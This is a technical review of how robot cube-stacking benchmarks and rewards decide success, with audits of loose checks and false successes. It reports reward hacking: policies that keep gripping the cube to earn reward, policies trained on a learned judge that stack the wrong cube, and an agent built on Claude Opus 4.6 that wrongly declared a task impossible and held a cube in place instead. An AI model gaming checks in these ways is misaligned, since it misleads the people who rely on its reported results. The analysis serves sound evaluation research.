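| 1 | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 13.3 mm | 26.7 mm |
| 3 | 10 mm | 30 mm |
| 4 | 8 mm | 32 mm |
| 9 | 4 mm | 36 mm |

Equal shifts in one direction are the worst case for a given tolerance. Random placement errors partly cancel out, but a gripper that always releases blocks slightly to one side would make the tower lean this way.

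A rest threshold like StackCube-v1's would reject the 15 mm staircase about 0.02 seconds after release, because the top cube would already be moving too fast. A 13 mm staircase is harder to catch because it stands. Each pair seems to have a margin of 7 mm, but the combined centre of mass of the upper two cubes is only 0.5 mm inside the base's edge, so a tilt of 0.7 degrees topples them.

Pairwise tests also reject some stable towers. Suppose the second cube is 24 mm to the right of the base and the third is 16 mm to the left of the second. The first pair fails a 20 mm test, and the second cube would fall if it were alone. But the third cube acts as a counterweight, bringing the upper two cubes' combined centre of mass to 16 mm from the base's centre, so the tower stands. A robot would have to prop up the second cube until the third was in place.

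For a tower with one block per level, the exact test uses joint centres of mass. *A Qualitative Model for Reasoning about Path and Support* (2026) describes a version that works from the top down. At each block, the program adds the block's weight to the weight above it, finds the centre of mass of that group, and checks that this point lies between the outer edges of whatever supports the group. This test accepts the counterweighted tower and rejects the 15 mm staircase. It requires the weight of every block, which a simulator can provide.

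A simpler test for equal 4 cm cubes requires every centre to be less than 10 mm from one vertical line. The combined centre of mass of any group of cubes is an average of their centres, so it is also less than 10 mm from the line, and therefore less than 20 mm from the centre of the cube below. Each cube's top extends at least 20 mm from its centre in every direction, so the tower stands however tall it is and however the cubes are turned. The rule also holds for cubes of different weights, provided each one's centre of mass is in its middle. A limit of 7.5 mm would leave a margin of at least 5 mm at every level.

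If the program fixed the line at the base's centre, it would reject a sound tower in which only the top cube is out of line, by 15 mm. It should therefore choose the line that best fits the centres. It would then reject fewer sound towers, though it would still reject the counterweighted one because its centres are spread over 24 mm.

Checking each block only as it arrives is safe if the program keeps track of which surfaces can bear weight. *Online 3D Bin Packing with Fast Stability Validation and Stable Rearrangement Planning* (2025), a study of robots that pack boxes, tracks the areas that can support a load at any point. A new box must have its centre of gravity above the support region formed by these areas, and afterwards only the part of its top directly above that region counts as support. In the 15 mm staircase, the second cube rests on a strip 25 mm wide. The third cube's centre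 is 10 mm outside that strip, so it fails the test. The method is cautious. With two cubes above the base, it allows equal shifts of up to 10 mm, although the tower would stand with shifts of up to 13.3 mm.

*ScaffoldM3C* (2026), which plans structures of Lego- or Tetris-style bricks, tests each brick's own centre against the bricks directly beneath it and ignores any load from above. Suppose four bricks, each three units long, are stacked so that each sits one unit further out than the one below. Every brick passes the test, but the combined centre of the top three is 2 units from the centre of the base brick, beyond its edge at 1.5 units. The stack would fall if the bricks were loose, though it might hold if they interlocked.

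### ManiSkill's pyramid

In StackPyramid-v1, another ManiSkill task, the robot must put a red cube next to a green one and then rest a blue cube on both. All three are 40 mm wide. According to the task's description, the blue cube must be still and on top of both others "to within half of the cube size", and the robot must not be grasping any cube. The *StackPyramid* page in RoboVerse, another collection of robot tasks, repeats these conditions.

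The code is much looser. As it stood in June 2026, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_pyramid* defined "next to" by horizontal distance alone:

√(x² + y²) ≤ √(40² + 40²) + 5 ≈ 61.6 mm.

Two cubes that touch corner to corner can have their centres 56.6 mm apart. The limit is 5 mm larger, so it covers every side-by-side placement. "On top" uses the same horizontal limit and also requires the two heights to differ by more than 20 mm. The code takes the absolute value of the difference, so the blue cube may be higher or lower. ManiSkill's StackCube-v1 requires a difference between 35 and 45 mm.

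The program tests whether the red and green cubes are "next to" each other and whether the blue cube is "on top" of each. It also requires the red and blue cubes to be still and not grasped, but it doesn't check either condition for the green cube.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Blue resting across red and green | Accepted |
| All three cubes touching the table | Rejected |
| Straight tower of three, in any order | Accepted |
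| Blue on red, with green up to about 21 mm away on the table | Accepted |
| Blue on red, with the robot holding green beside them, 10 mm above the table | Accepted |
| Red and green side by side on top of blue, with blue turned by 45 degrees | Accepted |

The straight tower passes because neighbouring cubes differ in height by 40 mm and the top and bottom cubes by 80 mm. Red and green count as "next to" each other even when one is on top of the other. The last row is an upside-down pyramid, which can stand because the turned blue cube's corners reach 28.3 mm from its centre, while the centres of the red and green cubes are only 20 mm out.

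In theory, the check would accept all four wrong arrangements, but no policy has been observed exploiting them. A policy could plausibly reach two of them. If it already knew how to stack one cube on another, it could build the straight tower by doing so twice. It could also put red somewhere near green and then set blue on either of them, which takes less precision than bridging the two. An evaluation that used this check would also count some failed bridges as successes.

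In a few episodes, even the first move may be unnecessary. The program scatters the cubes at the start as if each were a disc with a radius of 28.3 mm, which should keep their centres at least 56.6 mm apart. If the positions are otherwise random, red and green start within the 61.6 mm limit in about 2% of episodes, and the policy only has to put blue on one of them. The task has no shaped reward that would favour a real pyramid.

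A corrected test could require four things:

- Blue's centre is 35 to 45 mm above the centres of both red and green.
- Blue touches red and green, and nothing else.
- Blue's centre is within 10 mm horizontally of the midpoint between the other two.
- All three cubes are still, and no part of the robot touches any of them.

The first condition alone rejects every straight tower and the upside-down pyramid, provided the code subtracts the lower cubes' heights from blue's and keeps the sign. The second rejects a blue cube that rests on red with green nearby. The third rejects a blue cube that sits almost entirely on red and barely overlaps green, which contact flags would miss because blue touches both cubes. Counting the objects that touch the table, as *IMBench* does for towers, would help less. It would distinguish a pyramid, which has two cubes on the table, from a straight tower, which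 has one, but not from a blue cube on red with green nearby, which also has two.

### When the joint centre is not enough

Checking the joint centre of the upper blocks works for towers with one block per level, but it can mislead when two blocks sit side by side on one. One of the 51 block-building tasks in *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) is a T with two cubes on top of one. With 4 cm cubes, each upper cube's centre is 20 mm from the base's centre, exactly at the base's edge. If there is a slight gap between the upper cubes, both fall, one to each side. Their joint centre is still above the middle of the base, so a test that checks only that point would accept the stack. The solution is to turn the base by about 45 degrees, as in the upside-down pyramid.

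BuilderBench specifies each structure as a list of target positions for the cubes' centres. This leaves the robot free to find the right orientation, but a cube can also be at its target while the robot is holding it. An agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 failed to build the T, concluded that it was impossible, and settled for holding one of the upper cubes in place. It wrote in its notes that the best achievable result was two cubes out of three. In another task, where cubes must project far beyond the edge of the structure, Ghugare and colleagues added a target for an extra cube to deter the agent from holding the outermost one.

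A general test of balance has to consider every block separately. At each contact, the lower block can push the upper one up but can't pull it down. The structure can stand if some set of pushes makes the forces and turning effects on every block add up to zero. For loose blocks without friction, these conditions are linear equations in which no push may be negative, and standard software solves them quickly. The counterweighted tower passes this test, but the T with a gap and the 15 mm staircase fail. In the T, no push from the base can balance either upper cube. In the staircase, no set of pushes can balance both upper cubes at once.

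*Exact Spinal Optima and Numerical Bounds for the Single-Root Maximum Overhang Problem* (2026) adds a margin to a two-dimensional version of this test. It shortens every contact area by a fixed amount and requires the forces to act within the remaining part. The margin matters because structures designed for the greatest possible overhang balance on the corners of their blocks, so even a tiny error topples them.

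#### Checking the calculation against real structures

In *BrickSim*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared calculations of this kind with the behavior of real structures made of interlocking bricks, whose studs can also resist pulling and twisting through friction. They built 250 structures of up to 50 bricks, of which 232 stood without external support and 18 collapsed. For each structure, their program calculates how close the most heavily loaded connection is to slipping, and a score above 1 predicts collapse.

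| | BrickSim, limit 1 | BrickSim, limit 0.8 | StableLego, limit 1 | StableLego, limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable structures accepted, of 18 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stable structures rejected, of 232 | 0 | 15 | 27 | 36 |

BrickSim's accuracy at the standard limit was 97.2%, but a program that labelled every structure stable would have been right 92.8% of the time. BrickSim accepted 7 of the 18 structures that fell, which matters more for a success check than overall accuracy. All seven had scores close to the limit, so lowering it to 0.8 removed these false successes but produced 15 false failures. StableLego, an earlier program, rejected more sound structures than BrickSim at both limits. BrickSim took 1.3 milliseconds per structure on average, fast enough to run at every step of a simulation.

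A third program, BrickFEM, simulated how the bricks deform and move. It finished only 129 of the 250 structures within 20 minutes each and classified all of them as stable. Wen and colleagues attribute the stable results mostly to the program's default simulated time of half a millisecond, which is too short for gravity to move anything noticeably. MuJoCo, an ordinary physics simulator, made the opposite mistake with one brick structure, which stood in reality but gradually fell apart in simulation because MuJoCo didn't model the grip between studs.

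### Letting gravity decide

A simulator can test a whole structure of loose blocks without explicitly calculating balance, by letting gravity act and recording what is still standing. Hamrick, Allen and colleagues (2018) used this test in a game described in *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines*. Each puzzle showed a frozen tower of 2 to 10 blocks, at least one of which would move under gravity. The player could glue touching blocks together before gravity acted for 2 seconds. The player then earned 1 point for each block that hadn't moved, lost 1 for each use of glue, and gained 10 for keeping the tower stable with the least possible glue.

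In an example from Hamrick and colleagues, a six-block tower without glue keeps one block in place and scores 1 point. Using glue once saves three blocks, for a net 2 points. Using it twice, the minimum needed to save the whole tower, scores 14 points because of a large bonus.

The 25 people who finished the experiment averaged 900 points out of a possible 1,977. They worked mostly from the top down and were more likely to add unnecessary glue than to leave out glue that a tower needed.

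The computer players show why information about pairs of blocks isn't enough. One was a graph network, a neural network that represents each block as a node and passes information between nodes. After one round of passing, it can identify a block that is unstable on the one below, but it can't detect that a contact near the bottom needs glue, because the lower block fully supports the one directly above it and the problem comes from blocks further up. A second round, which brings in information from those blocks, greatly improved its predictions of where glue was needed.

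In the full game, a graph network that processed all pairs of blocks scored about 884 points more than an ordinary network. Adding information about which blocks were touching raised the graph network's score by another 183 points. A program that simulated the effect of each possible use of glue scored 156 points higher still. People scored between the ordinary network and the graph network without contact information.

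Two seconds is long enough to detect all but the most finely balanced falling towers. To detect precarious towers as well, the program would have to give them a small push.

Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019), in *Structured agents for physical construction*, also let physics act before judging a structure. Their agents placed blocks one at a time in a two-dimensional world, and after each placement the simulation ran until every block came to rest. The program then measured what the structure achieved:

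| Task | Reward | Cost of making a block sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 1 for each block that covers at least 90% of a matching target | 0.5 |
| Connecting | 1 for each of three raised targets that a block touches | None |
| Covering | The length of obstacle sheltered from above | 2 |
| Covering Hard | The same, with a limited supply of blocks | 0.5 |

A sticky block bonds to whatever it touches, so penalizing its use encourages agents to balance their structures. If any movable block touched an obstacle, the reward was zero and the episode ended, so an agent couldn't prop its structure against one.

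None of these rewards measures alignment between neighbouring blocks. *Connecting* accepts any arrangement that settles with a block touching the target, including a leaning or counterweighted one. *Silhouette* is stricter. For a square block 4 cm wide, 90% coverage allows a sideways error of at most 4 mm. Because the program measures the error from a fixed target, errors can't add up from block to block.

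The agents did better when they could plan by trying moves in the simulator. In the hardest scenes, planning raised the median reward from 2.17 to 2.72 out of 3 in *Connecting*, and from 3.60 to 4.61 in *Covering Hard*. Neither this study nor the gluing game uses a robot hand, so the programs never have to check whether a block has been released.

### Towers built by real robots

Because a real arm makes placement errors, even an exact calculation of balance can give the wrong answer. Noseworthy, Moses and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility*, had a Panda arm build towers of wooden blocks, some with a lead ball inside that moved the centre of mass off-centre. In their analytical model, the combined centre of mass of all the blocks above any given block must lie over the area where they rest on it. The tower must also stand after every placement, which a camera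 on the real robot's wrist checks by looking for the latest block near its expected position.

The team compared three ways of predicting whether a planned tower would stand. The analytical model assumes perfect placement. A noisy simulation also required the tower to survive 10 sets of random placement errors, with a standard deviation of 5 mm for each block. The third method was a group of graph networks trained on 400 towers that the robot had built over 55 hours. For each method, a planner chose five-block towers for three goals, and the robot built 10 towers per goal.

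| Goal | Analytical model: towers that stood | Noisy simulation | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest tower | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Longest overhang | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Most unsupported area | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The analytical model did worst when the goal rewarded overhang. A planner that maximises overhang will choose a tower so close to the limit of balance that an error of a few millimetres is enough to topple it. Reinforcement learning could exploit a stability test without a margin in the same way if the reward favoured extreme shapes. The noisy simulation avoids most of this problem by rejecting towers that stand only when every block is exactly in place. The difference between 24 and 27 successes could easily be chance, so a designer with a good simulator may not need the 55 hours of robot time.

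*Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2019) used a much simpler measure, the height of the stack as a fraction of the target height. The robot had to stack four cubes, using a depth camera's view of the table to choose where to grasp, push or place. A placement counted as successful if it made the stack taller. With a reward for each successful action, weighted by type, the robot completed only 2% to 13% of simulated trials. One policy repeatedly picked up a cube and put it back in the same place. It succeeded in 99% of its grasps but never finished a stack.

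The remedy was to give zero reward, but no negative penalty, and reset the scene whenever an action reduced the height of the stack, for instance by knocking it over. This change alone raised success to between 90% and 95%. Multiplying the reward by the current height brought it to 98%.

Another version of the reward accounts for badly placed cubes that cause trouble only later. It gives each action credit for the actions that follow, but the credit stops at the first failure. With the values Hundt and colleagues use, placing the second cube earns about 1.7 if the robot then finishes the stack without a mistake, but about 0.8 if the stack collapses when the robot adds the third cube. The robot therefore learns to avoid placements that are good enough for two cubes but not for a taller stack.

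Combined with a rule that steers the robot away from actions certain to fail, this reward led to success in every simulated test trial. The trained policy also completed every trial on a real robot without further training. However, the delayed credit does not apply to the top cube, because the trial ends with a double reward once that cube brings the stack to the target height. No later placement can then reveal that the cube was close to falling.

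## False successes found in trained policies and benchmark audits

Nearly all the false stacks described so far are theoretical cases that a check's rules would accept. There seem to be far fewer published cases of a trained policy reaching such a state and receiving credit for it. In one possible case, the robots of Lee and colleagues propped up a ten-sided object until the episode ended, but it is unclear whether the check passed those attempts. Recent audits of simulated tasks give firmer evidence of false successes.

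### A tower that passed just before it fell

Song and colleagues audited 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. For each task, a language model described what the instruction asks for and, separately, what the success check's code accepts. It then proposed up to four states that would meet one description but not the other, and wrote a short program to build each state in the simulator. The unmodified check evaluated each result, and a second model, which never saw the code, judged pictures of it.

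The first model proposed 568 states, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. The second model rejected about two thirds of those. In RoboTwin, the most common reason was that the state existed only because the program had teleported an object into place. Two people reviewed the 61 remaining defects and agreed with every one. They also reviewed 50 of the rejected states and found no real defects. The list is therefore reliable, but it may well be incomplete, since the model could propose only four states per task.

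RoboTwin's "stack blocks three" task has the staircase problem. The audit's program built a staircase of three blocks, with each pair within tolerance, and the check passed at the first step. Within 60 milliseconds the tower was falling and the check no longer passed, but RoboTwin ends an episode at the first pass, so the benchmark recorded a success. Song and colleagues repaired the check so that its conditions must hold for one second. No trained policy built this tower, so it isn't an observed exploit. The instruction also asks for the stack at the centre of the table, but the check accepts stacks elsewhere.

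RoboTwin's test for release is weaker than any described so far. The code reads the last command sent to the gripper and treats a value above 0.8 as open. Because the fingers take time to move, the check can pass on the next physics step, while they are still closed on the object. The "place object stand" task also has no height condition, and its check accepted a computer mouse that the gripper was holding 21 cm above the stand.

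Song and colleagues found ten RoboTwin defects in which the gripper still held the object when the check reported success. In eight, the check read the gripper command, and in the other two it had no release condition. When the team let these ten scenes continue with the gripper commanded to open, the object ended up in the correct place every time. The early verdict is therefore harmless if the policy would have gone on to release the object, but the recorded episode doesn't show whether it would have.

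In RoboCasa365, many tasks share a few placement functions that test only contact and horizontal distance. One of them counts fruit lying beside an overturned colander as being in the colander. A height condition would normally exclude this placement, and every task that calls the function has the same fault.

### Re-scoring trained policies

Song and colleagues tested whether trained policies reach such states by running publicly available ones and scoring the same attempts with both the original and the repaired checks. The table gives their results for all 50 RoboTwin tasks. The last column counts false successes in which the right conditions held only briefly.

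| Policy | Success rate, original check | Success rate, repaired check | Original successes that the repaired check rejects | Successes that did not last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 2 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | 9 |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.8% | 13 |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 11 |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 15 |

The percentages and counts imply about 260 attempts for LingBot-VA and slightly more than 1,000 for each of the others. Successes that did not last therefore make up about 1% of all attempts. In one example, a phone tips over within a second of being placed on its stand, which resembles a failed stack. The figures cover every kind of task, so the rate for stacking alone could be higher or lower.

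The weakest policy has the largest share of false successes, likely because weak policies more often stop just short of finishing, where a loose check still passes. The method probably undercounts false successes, because the robot kept moving after the original check had passed, and an attempt that only later met the repaired conditions still counted as a success.

Of the 175 false successes, 92 came from tasks such as pressing a bell or a stapler. The check tested for a contact point, which the simulator can report across an air gap of up to 2 cm. On "click bell", the repaired check cut X-VLA's success rate from 95% to 20% and π0.5's to zero, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. A stacking check that relied on the same kind of contact flag could in principle count a cube hovering above another as touching it.

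False failures were also common on some tasks. In "move stapler pad", the robot must put a stapler on a mat. The original check rejected a stapler turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction does not mention an angle. Evo-1 scored zero under the original check but succeeded in most attempts under the repaired one. In RoboDojo, where false failures dominate, one policy's score rose from 30.0% to 39.1% on the 11 tasks that Song and colleagues re-scored.

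These rates come from comparing the original success checks with repaired versions. People confirmed the defects in the original checks but did not watch every re-scored attempt, so the repaired checks may also contain errors. The repaired checks accepted 1,233 scripted demonstrations, which suggests that they are not too strict for a competent robot.

Chen and colleagues relied more on watching what the robot did. They became suspicious when policies that approximated others to save computing time scored higher than the originals. Recording every attempt on video would have added 85% to the running time, so they plotted each object's path against the region the check accepts and watched videos only where the plot looked wrong.

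Their corrections to the checks for two placing tasks moved the original policy from behind to ahead in both. Once the check accepted a shoe pointing either way on its mat, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%. For the bottle that rolled into the dustbin region, they required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. One accelerated policy then dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original stayed at 24%. They also found RoboCasa tasks in which the starting counter and the target counter could be the same object, so the check could pass before the robot moved.

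The tolerance alone can decide which policy looks better. In a task where the robot lines up a scanner with an object, the original policy had a success rate of 31% at a sideways tolerance of 25 mm, compared with 36% for an accelerated policy. At 50 mm, the original policy did better, with 58% compared with 50%. A stacking benchmark with a single alignment tolerance could mislead in the same way, since one policy may place most cubes precisely and drop the rest while another places nearly all of them roughly.

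Song and colleagues found that their repairs did not change the ranking of policies on any of the three benchmarks. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because Song and colleagues averaged over many tasks, most of them unaffected, while Chen and colleagues started from single tasks with odd results.

### Stacking rewards written by language models

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write shaped rewards for robot tasks, including cube stacking in ManiSkill2, an earlier version of ManiSkill. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write both the reward and the success check. The resulting tests for a stack are very different.

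| Condition | Xie and colleagues | Turcato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the upper cube | Within 25 mm of the ideal spot, in any direction | Within 5 mm horizontally, and at most 25.5 mm above or below the lower cube |
| Upper cube still | Required | Not tested |
| Gripper has let go | Required | Counts as failure |
| Lower cube | May move | Within 5 mm of its starting place |

#### The cube that the robot kept holding

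The first test in the table resembles StackCube-v1's and in principle has similar gaps. It accepts a 40 mm cube that is 19 mm off centre. It also accepts a cube resting on the lower one at any tilt, because even a cube balanced on one corner has its centre only 15 mm higher than a flat one.

In training, however, the shaped part of the reward caused the problem. People who watched videos of the trained robot reported that it picked up the cube, put it in place and never let go. The coded test also classed this as unsuccessful, so it was not a false success.

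The reward values in the code explain the behaviour. A robot holding the cube in place earned almost 3 per step: about 1 for having its hand at the cube, 1 for the grasp and about 1 for the cube's position. A finished stack earned 5. If the cube fell after release, the robot earned at most 1 for staying near it. By the same calculation as for robosuite's Stack task, releasing the cube increased the expected reward only if it succeeded more than half the time.

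The viewers' first comment was that the robot should release the cube after stacking it. GPT-4 responded by subtracting 3 from the reward while the robot gripped a cube that was already in place. It also moved the release condition from the line of code that defines "success" to a separate line. Anyone who later reused the "success" line as a check would have accepted a held cube.

The next policy stacked the cube only some of the time. The viewers, who were the researchers themselves, saw only the videos and the learning curve, and they asked for a denser reward. After that second round, the success rate had risen from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example of reward code for another task, and by less when it had started without one. The researchers' published comments concern release and reliability, so it is unknown how well centred the finished stacks were.

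#### A check that forbids letting go

In Turcato and colleagues' CubeStack task, the robot starts with a blue cube in its gripper and must place it on a red one. The human-written task description gave the distances in the table and counted losing contact with the blue cube as failure. GPT-4 turned this into code almost literally, so in every success both fingers are still touching the blue cube. Most people would call this holding one cube on top of another.

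The position limits are strict. If the cubes are 25 mm wide, as the height limit suggests, an accepted cube lying flat has its centre at least 7.5 mm inside the lower cube's edge and would probably stand if the robot let go. The check doesn't test whether the cube stands after release because the human description, which the model followed, left it out.

The reward at least doesn't encourage stalling. Success ends the episode and gives a reward of ten times the episode's length, multiplied by the sum of the current bonuses. With 1,000 steps and a bonus of 1 for each of two fingers on the cube, the reward is 20,000. Holding the cube for a whole episode without finishing the task yields at most 2,000.

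A companion task, CubesTowerSlide, comes close to a push test. The robot starts with the blue cube on the red one, and must let go and push the red cube 10 cm sideways while keeping the blue one on top. The check requires both cubes to have moved that far, with their centres within 10 mm of each other horizontally. A loosely balanced tower would probably fail.

However, the description also requires the robot to avoid touching the blue cube, and neither the reward nor the check tests for that. In theory, a robot could keep its grip on the blue cube, press down and drag both cubes along.

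Turcato and colleagues report high success rates on most of their ten tasks, but they measured success with checks that GPT-4 wrote. Videos show a real robot performing some of the tasks, without independently counting how many simulated successes a person would accept.

### Judging a stack from images

People can judge a stack by looking at it, and vision-language models, which take in both images and text, increasingly do the same. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

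The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and a policy really succeeds in 30% of its attempts. The judge would pass 39% of the attempts, and about two in five of those would be false successes. The share was much lower for the coded checks in RoboTwin, between 3% and 10%. Newer models may well do better, since Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025.

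Judges did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and worst when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where parts have to fit together, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success". For one failed stacking attempt, one judge model's written reasoning ended with the conclusion that there was no reason to believe the attempt had failed. Longer reasoning did not help, as wrong answers came with more of it than right ones. Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points.

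#### Whether a judge would notice a precarious stack

*FailBench* doesn't answer this, partly because Navasardyan and colleagues excluded attempts graded between success and failure. One of their sources, which covers tasks including stacking, has a "suboptimal" grade that they left out as ambiguous. They dropped a similar middle grade from two other sources. An off-centre or half-released stack would probably get a middle grade, so the 0.77 may overstate how well judges handle such cases.

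A judge working from camera images could probably catch some of these false stacks. If an image 640 pixels wide covers one metre of the table, a 40 mm cube is about 26 pixels wide and a 19 mm overhang is about 12. A person would notice that overhang at once, although StackCube-v1 accepts it. But a 19 mm overhang, which stands, differs by only about one pixel from a 21 mm overhang, which falls without support. The simulator's coordinates are far more precise, so code is better for measuring the margin. A camera may also miss a fingertip propping up the far side of a cube, unless a second view shows it.

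#### When training exploits the judge

The clearest observed exploit in a stacking task comes from a policy that Luo and colleagues trained to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of the attempt. Training more than tripled the share of wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements and eliminated them in the other two, as the team had predicted.

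The prediction rests on a known property of this kind of training, which penalises the policy for straying from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of each attempt is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong-cube stack took the place of a correct one, and whichever scored higher would spread.

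Overall accuracy figures can hide the problem. In a second task, opening a particular drawer, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Those attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure, which works out at about 91% without them.

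Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by re-rendering each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position. Moving the decoy then earns no reward, and wrong-cube stacks no longer become more common. Coded checks avoid this exploit because the code refers to each cube by name. The wrong-cube stacks don't indicate bad geometry, since the robot did stack a cube.

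These results seem to conflict with *FailBench*, in which judges mostly detected when a robot had handled the wrong object. Navasardyan and colleagues base that finding on informal inspection of a small share of the errors, and they tested attempts that no one had optimised against the judge. A judge that rarely makes this mistake on ordinary attempts can still be a poor reward if training makes the attempts it misjudges common.

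### Why documented cases are rare

One reason is that many current policies learn by imitating successful demonstrations, so they tend to fall short of a proper stack and rarely produce a strange arrangement. The re-scored RoboTwin policies fit this pattern, stopping the gripper just above the bell or placing the phone badly on its stand. This explanation does not cover policies that learn by trial and error from a reward, such as those of Xie and colleagues.

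Physics probably matters more for trained policies, because an unsupported bad stack falls too soon to earn much reward, while a robot that keeps hold of the cube can collect reward until the episode ends. The documented cases fit this well. The robot provided the support in the cases of the Lego brick, the ten-sided object and GPT-4's first reward, and none involved wedging an object or pressing it against another's side.

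Designers also fix many faults without publishing them. Popov and colleagues were unusual in listing the failures they met during design, and ManiSkill's reason for loosening its limit on rotation appears only as a comment in the code. Xie and colleagues described how their robot did not let go because their paper was about repairing rewards. In an ordinary project, someone would have changed a line of code and restarted training. Most papers do not look for such errors either. According to Song and colleagues, Wan and colleagues observed in their survey that researchers report a checker's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

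Precarious stacks that stand on their own can pass the success check. A policy that left every cube 15 mm off centre could score 100% on StackCube-v1, and the published success rate would not reveal the offset. Such stacks may be common. Reporting the offset of every accepted stack would show how common they are, and it would take little extra work because the simulator already has both cubes' positions.

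## What stricter checks cost in learning, and how the cost is reduced

StackCube-v1's 33 mm tolerance, which evaluations such as *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) still use, accepts a cube 15 mm off centre. A 10 mm tolerance would reject it. Tightening the tolerance is trivial, but it makes a sparse reward rarer during training.

### A toy model of the cost

Imagine a robot that can already pick up a 4 cm cube and carry it, but lets go at a random point in a 20 cm square centred on the lower cube. The chance that the cube ends up within r mm of the lower cube's centre is the area of a circle divided by the area of the square:

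p = πr² / 200²

Because r is squared, tightening the limit from 33 mm to 10 mm makes a pass about 11 times rarer when the check tests only horizontal position. The factor is smaller if the cube must also stay up unaided, because the cube would fall at some offsets that the 33 mm limit allows.

| Tolerance | Area the horizontal test accepts | Part of that area where the cube stands | Average drops per success |
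|---|---|---|---|
| 33 mm | 3,480 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 25 |
| 20 mm | 1,260 mm² | 1,260 mm² | 32 |
| 10 mm | 314 mm² | 314 mm² | 127 |
| 5 mm | 79 mm² | 79 mm² | 509 |

For free-standing cubes, tightening the tolerance from 33 mm to 10 mm makes learning harder by a factor of 5, and most of that increase occurs below 20 mm.

Each added condition multiplies the chance of success by another fraction. If the fingers open cleanly in half of all attempts, a release condition halves the successes. If a randomly moving arm has a 5% chance of knocking the stack over at each step, 60% of stacks last ten steps and 8% last fifty.

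The same multiplication shows why grasping and carrying the cube is often a bigger obstacle than the tolerance. If a policy that starts from random movements manages both in one attempt in 10,000, it will succeed once in 250,000 attempts under the 33 mm limit and once in about 1.3 million under the 10 mm limit. Either rate would be far too low for learning from a sparse reward.

The model breaks down once placements stop being random. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around the centre, with standard deviation σ in each horizontal direction. The share of placements within r is then

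1 − exp(−r²/2σ²).

When the placement error has a σ of 20 mm, tightening the alignment limit from 20 mm to 10 mm cuts the share of placements that pass from 39% to 12%. With σ at 5 mm, the share falls from almost 100% to 86%. A stricter limit therefore removes most of a beginner's passes but few of those made by a policy that already places cubes well. Shaped rewards and demonstrations reduce this loss by making placements accurate before learning depends on the strict test.

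### Learning to stack, 2017 to 2020

Early experiments suggest that getting as far as a placement was the larger obstacle. When Popov and colleagues started the task with the brick already in the gripper, the sparse reward was enough, and the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 simulated steps, or about 1,300 episodes. When both bricks started on the table, the same reward produced no successful policies.

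Adding a reward for grasping taught the arm to grasp, but slowly. Adding another for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. Policies completed the task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the brick approached its target position, and learning then took just under 10 million steps.

The team also tried starting each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack. With these starts, the sparse reward worked in every training run, within 1 million steps. Starting some episodes with the brick in the gripper was not enough. The saving is large, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

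*Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) used a check that did not test alignment. A stack counted if the smaller block touched another object but neither the robot nor the ground. Even with this looser check, DDPG, the standard algorithm that Popov and colleagues had extended, never learned the task. The paper's own method trains separate policies for simple auxiliary tasks, such as touching a block or moving it near another, and switches between them during an episode. A policy that has moved a block leaves the arm close to it, where a lifting policy is more likely to earn its own reward.

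This method learned to stack in about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or 900 hours of simulated robot time in total. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (2020) applied the approach to raw camera images and needed 20,000 episodes on each of 64 arms. The stacking policy is rewarded only when the success check passes, so the auxiliary tasks don't reward it for holding on to the block, but it can still learn to make false stacks that the check accepts.

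#### Demonstrations and taller towers

For *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), Nair, McGrew and colleagues recorded 100 human demonstrations in virtual reality. Their simulated arm stacked 5 cm blocks, and the check required every block's centre to be within 5 cm of its target at the end. In the table, "all or nothing" means that only a complete tower earned a reward.

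| Tower and reward | Learning with demonstrations | The same, with some episodes starting partway through a demonstration | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, all or nothing | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, all or nothing | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, all or nothing | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
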